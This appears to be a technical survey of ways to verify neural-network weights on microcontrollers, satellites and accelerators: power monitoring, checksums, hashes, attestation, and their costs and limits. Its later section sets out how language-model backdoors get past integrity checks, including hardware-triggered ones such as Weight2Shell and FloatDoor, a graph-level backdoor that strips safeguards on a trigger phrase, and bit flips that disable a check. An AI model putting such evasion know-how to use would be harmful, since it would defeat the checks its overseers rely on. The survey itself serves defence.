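CheckNet produces both false alarms and misses, so Comiter and colleagues report how often a falsified answer looks more suspicious than a genuine one. On two image networks, the rate was 98% to 99% for random answers, 95% to 97% for edited answers and 87% to 88% for replayed answers to a different picture. Only HashCheck can detect a replayed answer, because the answer itself is genuine.

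They also prove a limit on an attacker's chance of passing CrossCheck, but the proof assumes that the secret sets together have fewer places than the network has outputs. It doesn't cover the tested version, which has 300 places and 100 outputs.

The tests used falsified answers, not altered weights. All 30 sets depend on the same earlier layers, so if someone changed those layers to make cats look like ships, the sets would probably all vote for "ship". HashCheck alone would then have to detect the change, as it does with replayed answers.

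### Measuring power with Michscan

All these methods need the owner's help, because designing the test inputs or retraining the last layer requires the original model. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, developed a check for users who can't get that help but have the device in their hands. A processor's power use varies slightly with the numbers it handles, so changed weights leave a trace in it. The check works as follows:

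1. While the model is known to be good, the user runs it 500 times on one fixed input and records the power use during a chosen layer.
2. A filter keeps only a narrow band around 225 kHz, where this chip's calculations showed up most clearly.
3. One random recording becomes the template, and a program calculates how closely each of the other 499 matches it.
4. Later, the user runs the same input five more times and compares those recordings with the template too.

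The Mann–Whitney U test then ranks all 504 similarity values. If nothing has changed, the five new values should be scattered among the old ones, and the chance that all five would rank lowest is about 1 in 266 billion. Michscan raises an alarm when the probability of the observed ranking is below 1 in 100,000.

Paul and Zuzak tested this on an STM32F303RC, a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M4 processor. They used four small models, one each for recognising spoken keywords, people in pictures, ten kinds of object and handwritten digits. For each model they made 100 versions with a backdoor, 100 with a last layer retrained on wrong labels and 100 with four weights altered by a bit-flip attack. With 100 trials of each unaltered model, this makes 1,600 test cases. The table gives the number of correct decisions.

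| Model | Three recordings | Five recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 282 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Retrained last layer | 219 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Bit flips | 67 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Unaltered | 195 of 400 | 400 of 400 |

In a further test on the digit model, the check detected all 100 versions with a single changed bit in the second convolutional layer.

The results with three recordings are hard to explain. At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, false alarms should be extremely rare however many recordings the user makes. Yet the check raised an alarm for 51% of the unaltered models and only 17% of those with flipped bits. Paul and Zuzak point out that the test needs at least five values to be statistically valid, but the exact form of the test keeps its false-alarm rate even with three. If the healthy chip's power use had drifted since the reference recordings, false alarms should have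 become more likely with five recordings, but they disappeared. Another group therefore needs to confirm the perfect scores. Even if the scores are accurate, 400 correct decisions on unaltered models are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.7%, or roughly one false alarm every five months with daily checks.

### What a power reference depends on

The equipment is simple but has to be added to the circuit. Paul and Zuzak measured the voltage across a 10-ohm resistor in the power supply, using a converter that takes 96 million samples per second. They had the chip signal the start and end of each layer so that they could line up the recordings, although they suggest ways to do without this signal. A second, trusted processor has to make the comparison, since the chip under test could report a false result.

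The user must make new reference recordings for each device, and again after every approved change to the model. The check also depends on the model having been sound when it arrived, since the reference would include any backdoor the seller put in.

Power recordings from one chip may not work as a reference for another of the same type. Golder, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack*, measured 30 nominally identical microcontrollers while they encrypted the same data, and found that power readings differed between chips. A program trained on four chips to infer part of the secret key from power use was only about 8% accurate on some of the others. Further processing of the recordings raised the lowest accuracy to about 89%, so a shared reference might be possible, but Golder and colleagues did not study changes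 to neural networks.

Paul and Zuzak did not test the effects of temperature or ageing. They name temperature as a cause of normal variation and acknowledge that Michscan can't distinguish tampering from a failing component or a change in the surroundings. A reference recording made in a cool laboratory might therefore cause false alarms in a hot car. Recording over a range of temperatures would probably reduce false alarms, but the wider spread of normal values could hide small changes. As the device ages, the user would need to make new reference recordings from time to time, each when they have some other reason to trust the model.

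### Recomputing a result exactly

A device can also check a result by recomputing it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied this in *Signed but Steerable*, using a small computer, the Raspberry Pi 5, to run a language model that answered questions from a stored collection of texts. A separate small network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction. The device then found the passages whose directions were closest to the question's.

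Updates to the collection arrive with their vectors already computed. A signature proves who sent the vectors but not that they match the texts, so the device recomputes the vectors from the texts and compares them with the ones it received. The attacker in this study controls the received vectors but not the weights of the network that recomputes them.

Any tolerance in this comparison lets an attacker move a passage by up to that angle without being detected. Suppose the right passage is 30° from the question and the next closest is 35° away. With a tolerance of 2.6°, the attacker can move the wrong passage to 32.4°, where it still ranks second. With a tolerance of 38°, the attacker can move it to the question's own direction, where it ranks first. The attack works whenever the two passages' angles from the question differ by less than the tolerance. At 2.6°, that was true for 17% to 25%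 of the questions in one collection, depending on the network.

In a second paper, *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) moved the recomputation to a Hailo-8L, a low-cost neural processor that calculates with 8-bit integers. Its vectors were good enough for finding passages but differed considerably from the floating-point originals. To accept 99.9% of untampered vectors, the check would need a tolerance of about 38°, which would expose essentially every question in all five collections they examined to attack. In a full attack within this tolerance, the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 35%.

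The Hailo chip returned identical bits for 256 passages in five repetitions, with three batch sizes and after the program restarted. Outputs can therefore be compared exactly with a reference made on the same chip, with no tolerance for an attacker to exploit. Checking eight passages per second slowed the language model by 1.3%, compared with 23% to 31% when the main processor ran the checks.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested only one chip, so a second Hailo-8L might not produce the same bits. A new compiled model, runtime or firmware version could also change them, and the device would then need a new reference. Many other systems don't repeat their results exactly. In the first study, floating-point results varied with the batch size or the type of processor. So did 8-bit results when the software chose a new scale factor for each batch.

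For such systems, the device can round its own vector to the coarse codes that many databases use to store vectors, and compare the codes. Without tampering, calculations on different machines then disagree only when a value is almost exactly on a rounding boundary. In that case the device accepts either code but stores its own, so an attacker can't choose which one is stored.

The same approach could reveal altered weights, though neither study tested this. A device would record the model's exact outputs for a few fixed inputs when the model is approved, then rerun those inputs later and compare the outputs bit by bit. Any change to the weights that altered those outputs would cause a mismatch, even if the predicted label stayed the same.

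### When these checks are the only option

If trusted software can read the weights, a hash is the better check, because it also covers weights that no test input uses. Adding test inputs is still useful because they exercise parts the hash doesn't cover, such as the arithmetic unit and the program that runs the layers.

When a model is sealed or runs on someone else's computer, the user has to rely on external signs such as its outputs or power use. If the owner cooperates, test inputs are the easiest choice and need no extra hardware. They work best when the model returns probabilities and the same input always gives exactly the same result. Without the owner's help, a user can record the model's answers to ordinary inputs while it is known to be good, but will need many more inputs. Power measurement may detect smaller changes, but it requires a separate reference for each device and physical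 access, which most users of a remote service don't have.

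## What does checking cost on a small device, and how often can it run?

The time and energy a check takes depend mainly on how many extra bytes the device has to read from memory. Simple checks on weights that the device is already loading mostly add less than 2% to running time, so they can run for every input. A separate pass over the stored weights takes more time and energy, so a device usually runs it only at intervals. Most of these figures come from simulations or larger hardware. There appear to be no published measurements of a weight checksum, hash or MAC running on a microcontroller.

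### Size, weight and power

According to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), popular microcontrollers have 512 KB to 1 MB of flash, which often leaves 250 to 500 KB for the model. Satellite computers can be nearly as small. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used radiation-hardened computer with a 180 or 216 MHz processor and 2 MB of memory. Many small satellites therefore carry commercial hardware, which is faster and costs about a tenth as much but usually lacks ECC.

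Duplicating every calculation takes a lot of time and energy for a device with these limits. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes a satellite accelerator that can do each calculation twice and compare the results. In simulated fault tests, this reduced faulty runs by 96%. It added only 15% to the chip's area because the two halves of the existing circuit do the same work, but throughput fell by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%, so each calculation uses about 2.1 times the energy. Both halves use the same weights, so the comparison doesn't detect a changed weight.

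### How much storage the reference values need

The storage for checksums is the number of groups times the bits per group. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, or about 22,850 groups of 512. At two bits per group, RADAR's signatures take 45,700 bits, or 5.7 KB. Li and colleagues report 5.6 KB, which matches if a kilobyte is 1,024 bytes. By the same calculation, a 13-bit CRC for each group takes about 37 KB, close to the 36.4 KB they report.

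RADAR stores two bits per group of weights, so smaller groups take more storage. With groups of 8, it stores two bits for every 64 bits of weights, or 3.1%. For a 500 KB model, that is 15.6 KB of protected memory, a large share of the SRAM on many microcontrollers. Groups of 512 would need only 244 bytes.

Correcting errors takes far more storage than detecting them. Wang and colleagues note that software ECC typically needs five extra bits to correct one flipped bit in each byte, which adds 62.5% to storage.

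A device that verifies weights before using them also needs memory to hold them until the check finishes. In simulations by Qi and colleagues, a design with one tag per segment needed a 32 KB buffer for each stream of data. SILK, which checks smaller units as they arrive, needed 2.5 KB for similar protection.

### RADAR against a CRC

Li and colleagues timed both checks in gem5, a program that simulates a computer's processor and memory. One run of the ResNet-18 network took 3.268 seconds without a check.

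| Check on ResNet-18, groups of 512 | Added time | Share of inference time |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR without interleaving | 0.019 s | 0.58% |
| RADAR with interleaving | 0.060 s | 1.83% |
| 13-bit CRC | 0.317 s | 9.7% |
| 10-bit CRC on the sign bits only | 0.315 s | 9.6% |

The overhead of under 1% in the paper's abstract applies only to RADAR without interleaving. The detection rate of about 96% that the paper highlights was achieved with interleaving, which raises the overhead to 1.83%. On the smaller ResNet-20, with groups of 8, RADAR with interleaving added 5.27% overhead and a CRC added 27%.

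The simulated computer had eight ARM Cortex-M4F cores running at 1 GHz, with two levels of cache. Real Cortex-M4F microcontrollers usually have a single core that runs much slower. A slower processor slows down both the network and the check, so the percentages may still be roughly right. Many microcontrollers also have a built-in CRC circuit, which could make a CRC much faster than in this test.

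In the simulation, RADAR with interleaving took about 41 clock cycles per weight, assuming all eight cores shared the work. The microcontroller that Paul and Zuzak used for their power measurements runs at up to 72 MHz. If it also needed 41 cycles per weight, it would check roughly 1.8 million weights per second at full speed, or a 500 KB model in about 0.3 seconds.

The overhead also depends on how often the network uses each weight. ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, so it uses each weight about 150 times on average, while the check processes each weight once. A fully connected layer uses each weight once per input, so a software check could take about as long as the layer itself. The same is true of language models that generate text for one user, because they use most weights once per word. Processing several inputs together reduces the overhead, since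 one check then covers all of them.

### HASHTAG and the choice of baseline

The developers of *HASHTAG* measured their check on a Jetson TX2, a small computer with an ARM processor and a graphics processor. Hashing two layers of ResNet-18 took 0.7 milliseconds. How small that looks depends on the inference time used for comparison:

- On the graphics processor, inference took 198.5 milliseconds, so the check added 0.35%.
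- On the ARM processor, inference took 20.9 seconds, so the check added about 0.003%.

The overheads reported for *HASHTAG* and RADAR don't show which is faster, because the two methods ran on different hardware. *HASHTAG* reports an overhead of 0.01% for a version that hashes seven layers, and concludes that it is 183 times faster than RADAR, whose overhead is 1.83%. But the 0.01% is a share of the 20.9 seconds that inference takes on the slow processor, so the overhead is about 2 milliseconds. That is roughly 1% of the inference time on the graphics processor. RADAR's percentage is less than twice that, and RADAR checks every layer.

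Hashing all of ResNet-18 would take much longer than 0.7 milliseconds, because each step of the Pearson hash has to wait for the previous table lookup. If a step takes about five clock cycles at 2 GHz, hashing all 11.7 million weights would take about 29 milliseconds, or 15% of the inference time on the graphics processor. Hashing several layers in parallel would reduce the time.

### The costs side by side

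The table collects the main published overheads, including those from earlier sections. A dash means the source gives no figure. The percentages are for different networks and machines, so they are more useful for judging the rough size of the overhead than for ranking the methods.

| Check | Added time | Added storage | Added memory traffic | Added chip area | Added power or energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
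| Two-bit checksum, ResNet-18 (Li and colleagues) | 0.58%; 1.83% with interleaving | 5.6 KB | – | – | – | Simulated |
| 13-bit CRC, ResNet-18 (Li and colleagues) | 9.7% | 36.4 KB | – | – | – | Simulated |
| Hash of two layers, ResNet-18 (*HASHTAG*) | 0.35% | 514 bytes | – | – | – | Measured on a Jetson TX2 |
| xxHash of every layer (Guo and colleagues) | 0.12% to 1.76% | – | – | – | – | Measured on a desktop graphics card |
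| One tag per 64 bytes, phone chip (Xuan and colleagues) | 11% | 12.5% | 12.6% | – | – | Simulated |
| One tag per layer, phone chip (Xuan and colleagues) | Under 1% | 8 bytes per layer | 0.03% | – | – | Simulated |
| SILK's streaming check (Qi and colleagues) | 0.41% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 25% | 5.4 mW | Simulated; synthesised at 7 nm |
| SANAI's checking circuit (Rahaman and colleagues) | No waiting cycles | None | None | 0.41% | 0.63% of dynamic power | Synthesised at 45 nm |
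| Parity with encryption (Maji and colleagues) | – | None | – | 5.9% | 37% per multiply-and-add | Measured on a chip |
| ABFT on 8-bit layers (the Facebook program) | Under 20% | – | – | – | – | Measured |
| ABFT on language models (Altenbernd and colleagues) | 6% to 13% | – | – | – | – | Measured |
| Norm bound on language models (Altenbernd and colleagues) | Under 5% | – | – | – | – | Measured |
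| Attention-layer check (Titopoulos and colleagues) | – | – | – | 4.6% | 1.5% | Simulated circuit at 28 nm |
| Power monitoring (Paul and Zuzak) | Five inferences per check | None on the chip | None | Separate equipment | – | Measured on a microcontroller |
| Every calculation done twice (Tedeschi and colleagues) | 92% | – | – | 15% | 113% per calculation | Chip design at 12 nm |

"Synthesised" means that software translated the circuit design into logic gates for a particular manufacturing process and estimated their size, speed and power use. These estimates are more reliable than counting operations, but they don't replace measurements on a finished chip.

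### What SANAI's circuit adds

Rahaman and colleagues connected their checking circuit to a small accelerator that runs an image network with 140,384 weights. The circuit raised dynamic power, the power used by switching, from 113.1 to 113.8 milliwatts. They describe these power figures as only directional because they lacked the data for a precise timing simulation.

The power increase is small partly because the circuit is idle most of the time. The accelerator fetches weights in 3.2% of its clock cycles, and the circuit's clock runs only during those cycles. A network that uses each weight less often would keep the circuit busier.

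The checking circuit never stalls the accelerator, but the design that includes it has a minimum clock cycle of 31.1 nanoseconds instead of 30.4. If that difference remained in a finished chip, the network would run about 2.5% slower at top speed. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the difference to how the design software rearranged other parts of the accelerator, and they expect a later design step to remove it.

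They also built a conventional ECC checker for comparison. Without error correction, its logic was 12% smaller than theirs, but it needs separately stored parity bits, which add 10.94% to the model's size. The parity bits also increase memory traffic by 10.94% over the unprotected model. The paper's figure of 9.86% is the parity's share of the new, larger total.

*BARE-AI* (2026) points out that the overhead of ECC grows with the number of flips it must handle. It proposes counters that check for unusual layer outputs, with an overhead that stays the same however many bits an attacker flips. Checksums and hashes share this advantage over ECC, since they process the same amount of data regardless of how many bits have changed.

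### Why memory reads dominate the energy

Reading a weight from memory can take far more energy than calculating with it. Rahaman and colleagues use published estimates of 20 picojoules per bit read from DRAM and 0.156 picojoules per bit read from on-chip SRAM. Reading an 8-bit weight therefore takes 160 picojoules from DRAM and 1.25 from SRAM. Adding a number to a running sum takes about 0.1 picojoules, by commonly used estimates.

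A simple checksum adds very little energy if the device has already loaded the weight from DRAM. Fetching the weight again just for the check takes over a thousand times as much energy as adding it to the checksum.

For a 12 MB model in DRAM, a separate pass over the weights uses about 1.9 millijoules. Running it before each of 30 inferences per second would use 58 milliwatts, about half the dynamic power of Rahaman and colleagues' whole accelerator, and 360 MB/s of memory bandwidth. Checking the weights as they load needs no extra reads, except for any reference values stored off-chip.

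Extra storage increases energy use most when it pushes a model out of on-chip memory. Rahaman and colleagues calculate that fetching the weights of a model that just fits into 1 MB of SRAM takes 1.3 microjoules per inference. If ECC bits made the model too large to fit, fetching it from DRAM would take 186 microjoules.

When reading memory takes less energy, the check's own circuits account for a larger share of the total. Qi and colleagues assumed that reading takes 20.3 picojoules per bit for ordinary DRAM and 3.97 for HBM2, a stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Their results for reading a language model's weights imply that SILK increased energy use by about 2.5% with ordinary DRAM and 9% with HBM2, and added only 0.41% to the time.

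These estimates cover DRAM and SRAM. A microcontroller that reads its weights from flash would need its own measurements.

### Continuous and periodic checks

A check during loading runs as often as the device loads the weights. If the device fetches every weight for each input, the check can detect a change before the device outputs its next answer. If the weights stay in on-chip memory between inputs, nothing triggers the check, and the device needs a separate pass to verify them.

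A background program that scans a 12 MB model at 1 MB/s would take 12 seconds per pass. In that time, a network running 30 inferences per second would produce 360 results, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 180 metres.

The longest delay before an alarm can exceed one pass. Suppose a bit flips just after the program has read the first weight. The program reads that weight again 12 seconds later. If one hash covers the whole model, the program can't compare it until the second pass ends, another 12 seconds later. In general, the longest delay is

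time between the starts of two passes + time to read everything covered by one reference value.

| Schedule for the 12 MB model | Longest delay | Inferences in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scan, one hash for the model | 24 s | 720 |
| Continuous scan, one hash for each of 20 equal layers | 12.6 s | 378 |
| One scan per hour, one hash for the model | 3,612 s | 108,360 |
| Check as each weight loads for every input | Under one inference | 0 or 1 |

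Storing one hash per layer therefore nearly halves the longest delay and takes a few hundred more bytes. The device can also spread out the work by checking one layer after each inference. With 20 layers and 30 inferences per second, it would check every layer once in 0.67 seconds. For a 12 MB model, it would read 18 MB/s, one-twentieth of the rate needed for a full scan before every inference.

A schedule designed for random faults may fail against an attacker who can write to memory, because they could change the weights just after a scan and restore them before the next one. Scanning the layers in a secret random order makes this harder to time. However, if each round covers every layer once in a new order, the longest gap between two checks of the same layer almost doubles, because the layer may come first in one round and last in the next.

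### How often radiation makes a scan necessary

How often a device should scan for random errors depends on the error rate. Wang and colleagues cite a rate from a three-year record of commercial memory chips on the JASON-2 satellite, and Tedeschi and colleagues give three other rates for space. The rates vary greatly when applied to a 12 MB model (96 million bits).

| Conditions | Flips per bit per day | Flips in the model |
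|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, typical estimate | 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | One in three weeks |
| Geostationary orbit, 28 nm SRAM, quiet sun | 4.66 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | One every two days |
| JASON-2, commercial memory | 4.76 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 46 per day |
| Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event | Up to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 11 per second |

At the JASON-2 rate, one flip occurs about every half hour, so a 12-second scan would rarely find more than one. In an extreme solar event, about 130 bits could flip during a single scan.

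Only some networks tolerate that many random flips. Wang and colleagues injected simulated radiation errors into networks for five satellite image tasks. With 500 flips, the networks for two of the tasks lost 10% or more of their accuracy in over a fifth of the runs. In the worst case with 100 flips, one classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 2.2%. At the JASON-2 rate, a 12 MB model would take about two days to collect 100 flips, so a daily scan would usually detect errors before that many accumulated.

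Satellite engineers call a regular pass that also repairs errors "scrubbing". According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), scrubbing uses memory bandwidth and leaves intervals between checks. A network that tolerates more errors can go longer between passes. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) train networks so that each row of weights closely follows a smooth pattern. When the network runs, the software looks for weights that depart sharply from the pattern and estimates their values from the other weights.

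In simulations on six tasks that predict a number, Ma and Bloom's method allowed a median of 2.04 times as long between clean reloads before the prediction error rose by 5%, while ordinary ECC allowed 1.62 times as long. When the limit was a 50% rise in error, their method allowed 1.96 times as long and ECC only 1.07 times, probably because about a third of the simulated particle strikes flipped several neighbouring bits, which ordinary ECC can't correct. Their method requires special training and extra calculation in every run, and it doesn't show that the stored weights are still the approved ones.

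### Where measurements are missing

Paul and Zuzak's power monitoring is the closest published test on microcontrollers, but it uses a separate processor to do the checking. Timing a checksum, a CRC and SHA-256 on one common chip, with the weights in flash, would answer most of the open questions about how much computation checking takes. SHA-256 might take about 50 clock cycles per byte in software. At 72 MHz, checking a 500 KB model would then take about 0.35 seconds, which is acceptable at start-up or once a minute but not for every input.

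For **FPGAs**, the GuardNN and Securator prototypes don't show how much overhead a complete integrity check adds, because neither had one. Unlike other chips, an FPGA also has to scrub the memory that defines its circuits, because that memory can change. According to *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025), reliable operation requires both frequent scrubbing and redundant circuits.

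Wang and colleagues ran ground tests on a payload computer identical to one on an orbiting satellite. They measured its speed, memory use and power with a network redesigned to tolerate errors, but not how a weight check would affect them. There appear to be no comparable figures for drones, where a check would draw power from the same battery as flight control and cameras.

Valme, Beauchaine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity Enhancing Protocols*, compared ways to protect network messages in nuclear plants. They used virtual machines, so their timings can help in choosing between methods but don't show how long a check takes on a small device. Verifying a MAC took about one-thirtieth as long as verifying a signature made with ECDSA, a common method. The gap would shrink for long data, because both methods would spend most of their time reading and hashing it. Replacing a signature with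 a MAC therefore gains little speed when a device checks a large model as a whole, but the difference would be decisive if it checked many small blocks separately.

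## What does a passed check fail to prove?

A passed check proves at most that the weights matched the reference value when the check read them. The approved model may already contain a backdoor, the program may use the weights incorrectly, or an attacker may have disabled the check. The weights can also change after the check, and correct weights can produce a wrong answer if someone alters the input.

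### Backdoors in the approved model

Developers compute the reference value from the model they approve. If that model already contains a backdoor, it will pass the check, and removing the backdoor will make it fail.

Testing before approval may not find the backdoor either, because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The change can also be small. Microsoft researchers created a backdoor by modifying a handful of dormant neurons in a language model, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (November 2026). A hash check would reveal such an edit, but only if the reference hash was computed before the edit was made.

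CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor that acts only on certain hardware. The security company ran the same Qwen language model on a Mac and on a server with an NVIDIA A100 graphics card. It connected each copy to Codex, a coding agent with permission to run commands, and typed the same greeting. The agent opened the Calculator program when it used the model on the Mac, but only replied politely when it used the model on the server. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hash, and the model contained no test for the name of the device.

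The two machines treat extremely small numbers differently. In bfloat16, numbers closer to zero than 2<sup>−126</sup> are called subnormal. CertiK doubled the subnormal numbers 2<sup>−130</sup> and −2<sup>−130</sup> in 4,096 trials. The A100 gave the correct result every time, while the Mac always gave zero.

CertiK used this difference to build a switch into the weights. It trained the model to request the command, then trained a small part of the network, the gate, to suppress the request. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that a tiny value in the gate survives on the server but becomes zero on the Mac. The gate then stops working, and the model requests the command. A hash covers the stored bytes, which are identical on both machines, but not the arithmetic that makes the model behave differently on each.

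Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, built a similar backdoor that needs no special prompt. Their training first enlarges the small numerical differences between two platforms into a clear signal inside the model, then makes that signal trigger a harmful behaviour. They demonstrated the method on hardware including NVIDIA graphics cards, Google's AI chips and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba. One altered model was three times as likely to write insecure code on the target platform, while its scores on two standard benchmarks stayed similar across platforms. An auditor with different hardware could therefore approve the model without noticing the backdoor.

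These methods have much less to exploit in networks that use only integers, because integer arithmetic involves almost no rounding. But Loose and colleagues cite earlier backdoors that stay dormant until someone quantizes or compiles the model. Developers who test only the floating-point original could miss such a backdoor and then activate it when they convert the model. They should test the final 8-bit model on the device that will run it, and compute the reference value from that model.

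### Changes to the program

Developers often compile a network into a standalone program that contains both the weights and the instructions for using them. In *BITSHIELD* (2025), Chen, Yuan and colleagues examined 13 image classifiers compiled this way. They flipped each bit of the instructions in turn and measured each classifier's accuracy.

On average, 2.88% of the bits reduced the classifier to random guessing when flipped alone. About 80% of these flips made it give the same answer for most pictures. The three quantized classifiers had a smaller share of damaging bits, 0.5% to 2.2%, but each still had more than 11,000. None of these flips changes the weights, so a hash of the weights would still match.

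The same kind of flip can disable a check. In one example, a single flip changes a copy instruction into a return instruction, which ends the current function early. If the checksum comparison comes later in that function, the processor never reaches it. On a microcontroller, an attacker with physical access might use a brief electrical fault to make the processor skip the comparison. The stored program would be unchanged, so a hash of it would still match.

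Programs also rely on shared libraries for basic calculations. Yan and colleagues describe an attack in which one flipped bit in such a library corrupts every neural network that uses it. But most changes to a library are harmless. When the researchers reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in one maths library, only 85 reversals lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 and another 148 made the program crash or hang.

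Some model files also store the network's computational graph, which specifies the operations to run. *ShadowLogic* describes a backdoor that adds a step to this graph. When a prompt starts with a trigger phrase, the step removes the model's safeguards against harmful requests. Hashes of the original weight tables would not cover this step, so the reference values should cover the whole model file, as well as the program and its libraries.

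### How BitShield protects its own check

Chen and colleagues' defence, BitShield, computes a checksum of the program's instructions before each layer and stops the program if the checksum doesn't match. An attacker could skip this comparison, so BitShield has a second check, the guard, whose calculation depends on the same checksum.

After each answer, the guard calculates a gradient for the last layer. The gradient measures how strongly the layer's weights affect the difference between the answer and an even guess across all categories. During preparation, the developers record the range of gradient sizes for the training pictures and widen it slightly. For example, if the sizes run from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, the guard accepts values from 1.1 to 11.5. A value outside the range suggests that the weights or the program have changed.

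To tie the guard to the program, the compiler XORs some of the numbers the guard needs with the approved checksum. The running program recomputes the checksum and XORs the stored numbers with it, which restores the originals only if the checksum is unchanged. For example, the checksum 1100 turns the number 0101 into 1001, and applying 1100 again restores 0101. If a change to the program makes the checksum 1110, the result is 0111 instead. The guard then calculates with a wrong number and will probably produce a value outside the range.

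An attacker can't avoid this by skipping one instruction, because the compiler spreads the XOR steps through the guard's code. However, the paper leaves it to the user to compare the guard's final value with the accepted range. If that comparison runs in the same program, an attacker could target it too, so running it on a separate processor would be safer.

Chen and colleagues tested BitShield against 7,500 simulated Rowhammer attacks, assuming the attacker knew the program, the weights and the defence. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without causing an alarm or a crash.

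| Outcome | Attacks on the program | Attacks on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker found no usable bits | 2,346 | 88 |
| Program checksum raised an alarm | 1,257 | 0 |
| Guard raised an alarm | 1,254 | 2,225 |
| Accuracy fell too little | 143 | 0 |
| Attack succeeded | 0 | 187 |
| Total | 5,000 | 2,500 |

With BitShield, the attack success rate fell from 98.75% to 2.49%, which gives the reported mitigation rate of 97.51%. That rate includes attacks that never started or did too little damage to succeed. Alarms stopped 4,736 attacks, or 63%.

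All the successful attacks on BitShield changed weights. When the attacker could avoid up to 90% of the weight bits that most affect the guard, the success rate of weight attacks rose from 7.5% to about 15%. A full hash of the weights would detect all of these changes as long as nobody disabled it, so BitShield works better alongside a hash than in place of one.

BitShield increased running time by 2.47% on average on a server processor. The increase ranged from 0.4% to 8.2% and was highest for a network with 1,000 categories, which has a large last layer.

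Yan and colleagues write that the guard doesn't work for quantized models, such as the 8-bit networks on small devices, because their gradients can't be calculated. Chen and colleagues left quantized models out of their tests of the defence. The XOR method itself needs no gradients, so a device could perhaps apply it to another check, such as the stored sums in ABFT, but neither paper tests this.

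### When the attacker controls the machine

An attacker who takes over the operating system, as in the GPUThor attack, can delete a software check or make it report a match every time. If ordinary software can read the MAC key, the attacker can also compute a valid tag for any weights.

Secure on-chip memory can stop an attacker from replacing the reference value or reading the key, but it can't ensure that the comparison takes place. The attacker might also give the checker a clean copy of the weights while the network uses an altered one. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes the same attack on program checks, in which an infected device uses a stored copy of the correct program to answer them.

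Remote attestation is a check in which another computer, the verifier, makes the comparison. The verifier sends the device a new random number, called a challenge. The device computes

response = MAC<sub>key</sub>(challenge, memory contents)

and the verifier compares the response with the one it expects from the approved contents. Because each challenge is new, an attacker can't send back an old response.

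This works only if the infected software can't compute the response itself. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, build on a design for very small microcontrollers that assumes the attacker controls all the ordinary software. It has three protections:

- The checking code is in read-only memory, so the attacker can't alter it.
- Only that code can read the key.
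- A small circuit monitors the processor's current instruction and its memory accesses, and resets the chip if anything breaks the rules. This also prevents changes to the memory during the check.

An attacker can still stop the device from responding, but the verifier will notice the missing response.

A checker on the same device can work without a remote verifier, but it must read the weights itself, as SANAI's checking circuit does, and not get them from the main processor. Some methods use a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the operating system can't access. NeuroPots, for example, keeps a clean copy of the weights there.

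Even a fully independent checker verifies only the data it reads. An attacker who controls the rest of the machine could leave the weights unchanged and replace the network's output before it reaches the brakes or the pump.

### The gap between check and use

An attacker can change a model after it passes a check but before it is used, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If scans are periodic, the attacker can also undo the change before the next one. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues give the example of sensors that measure a city's energy use. An attacker could make a sensor report false readings, then restore its original program just before the daily check. Checking at unpredictable times may not help, because the malicious program can erase itself when it receives the request for a check.

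RATA adds a circuit that records when the program memory last changed. Software can't alter this record, and the MAC covers it. The verifier compares the recorded time with that of the last approved update, so it detects a change even if the attacker has since undone it.

Small devices rarely have the secure clock this requires, as *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) notes. A second version of RATA therefore uses the verifier's challenges to mark time, since the verifier knows when it sent each one. RATA can also save time, because a device usually doesn't have to reread all its memory if nothing there has changed since the last full check.

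If a microcontroller stores its weights as part of the program, the same record could also cover the weights. But the circuit detects only changes made through ordinary writes. Radiation and lasers can alter memory without a write, so the device would still need to check the weights themselves.

A check on stored weights can also miss changes that occur as the weights travel to the chip. In *Deep-Dup* (2020), Rakin, Luo and colleagues attacked weights during transfer from external memory to an FPGA that two users shared. The attacker's circuits overloaded the shared power supply, which disturbed the transfer. The chip then received one packet of weights twice and missed the next one, while the weights in external memory stayed correct.

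A single fault of this kind ruined the compact network MobileNetV2. On ResNet-50, 20 faults among 23 million packets made the network misclassify every test picture of an ostrich. Cloud providers did not yet let several users run circuits on one FPGA at the same time, so the researchers built their own shared system for the tests.

To detect this attack, the device would have to check the weights after they arrive in its on-chip buffer.

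### Altered inputs and intermediate values

An attacker can cause a wrong answer without changing anything in the device by giving the network an adversarial example. This is an input with small changes chosen to mislead the network, such as a few altered pixels in a picture. The network processes this input with the approved weights, so the integrity check correctly passes.

Attackers can also alter the values that the network calculates while processing an input. Chen and colleagues considered this impractical because the device overwrites these values for every input, so the attacker would need a new plan each time. Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) weaken that argument for language models in *CacheTrap*. They flipped one bit in the model's cache of keys and values. The same position worked for any prompt, and they needed to know only the model's architecture to find it.

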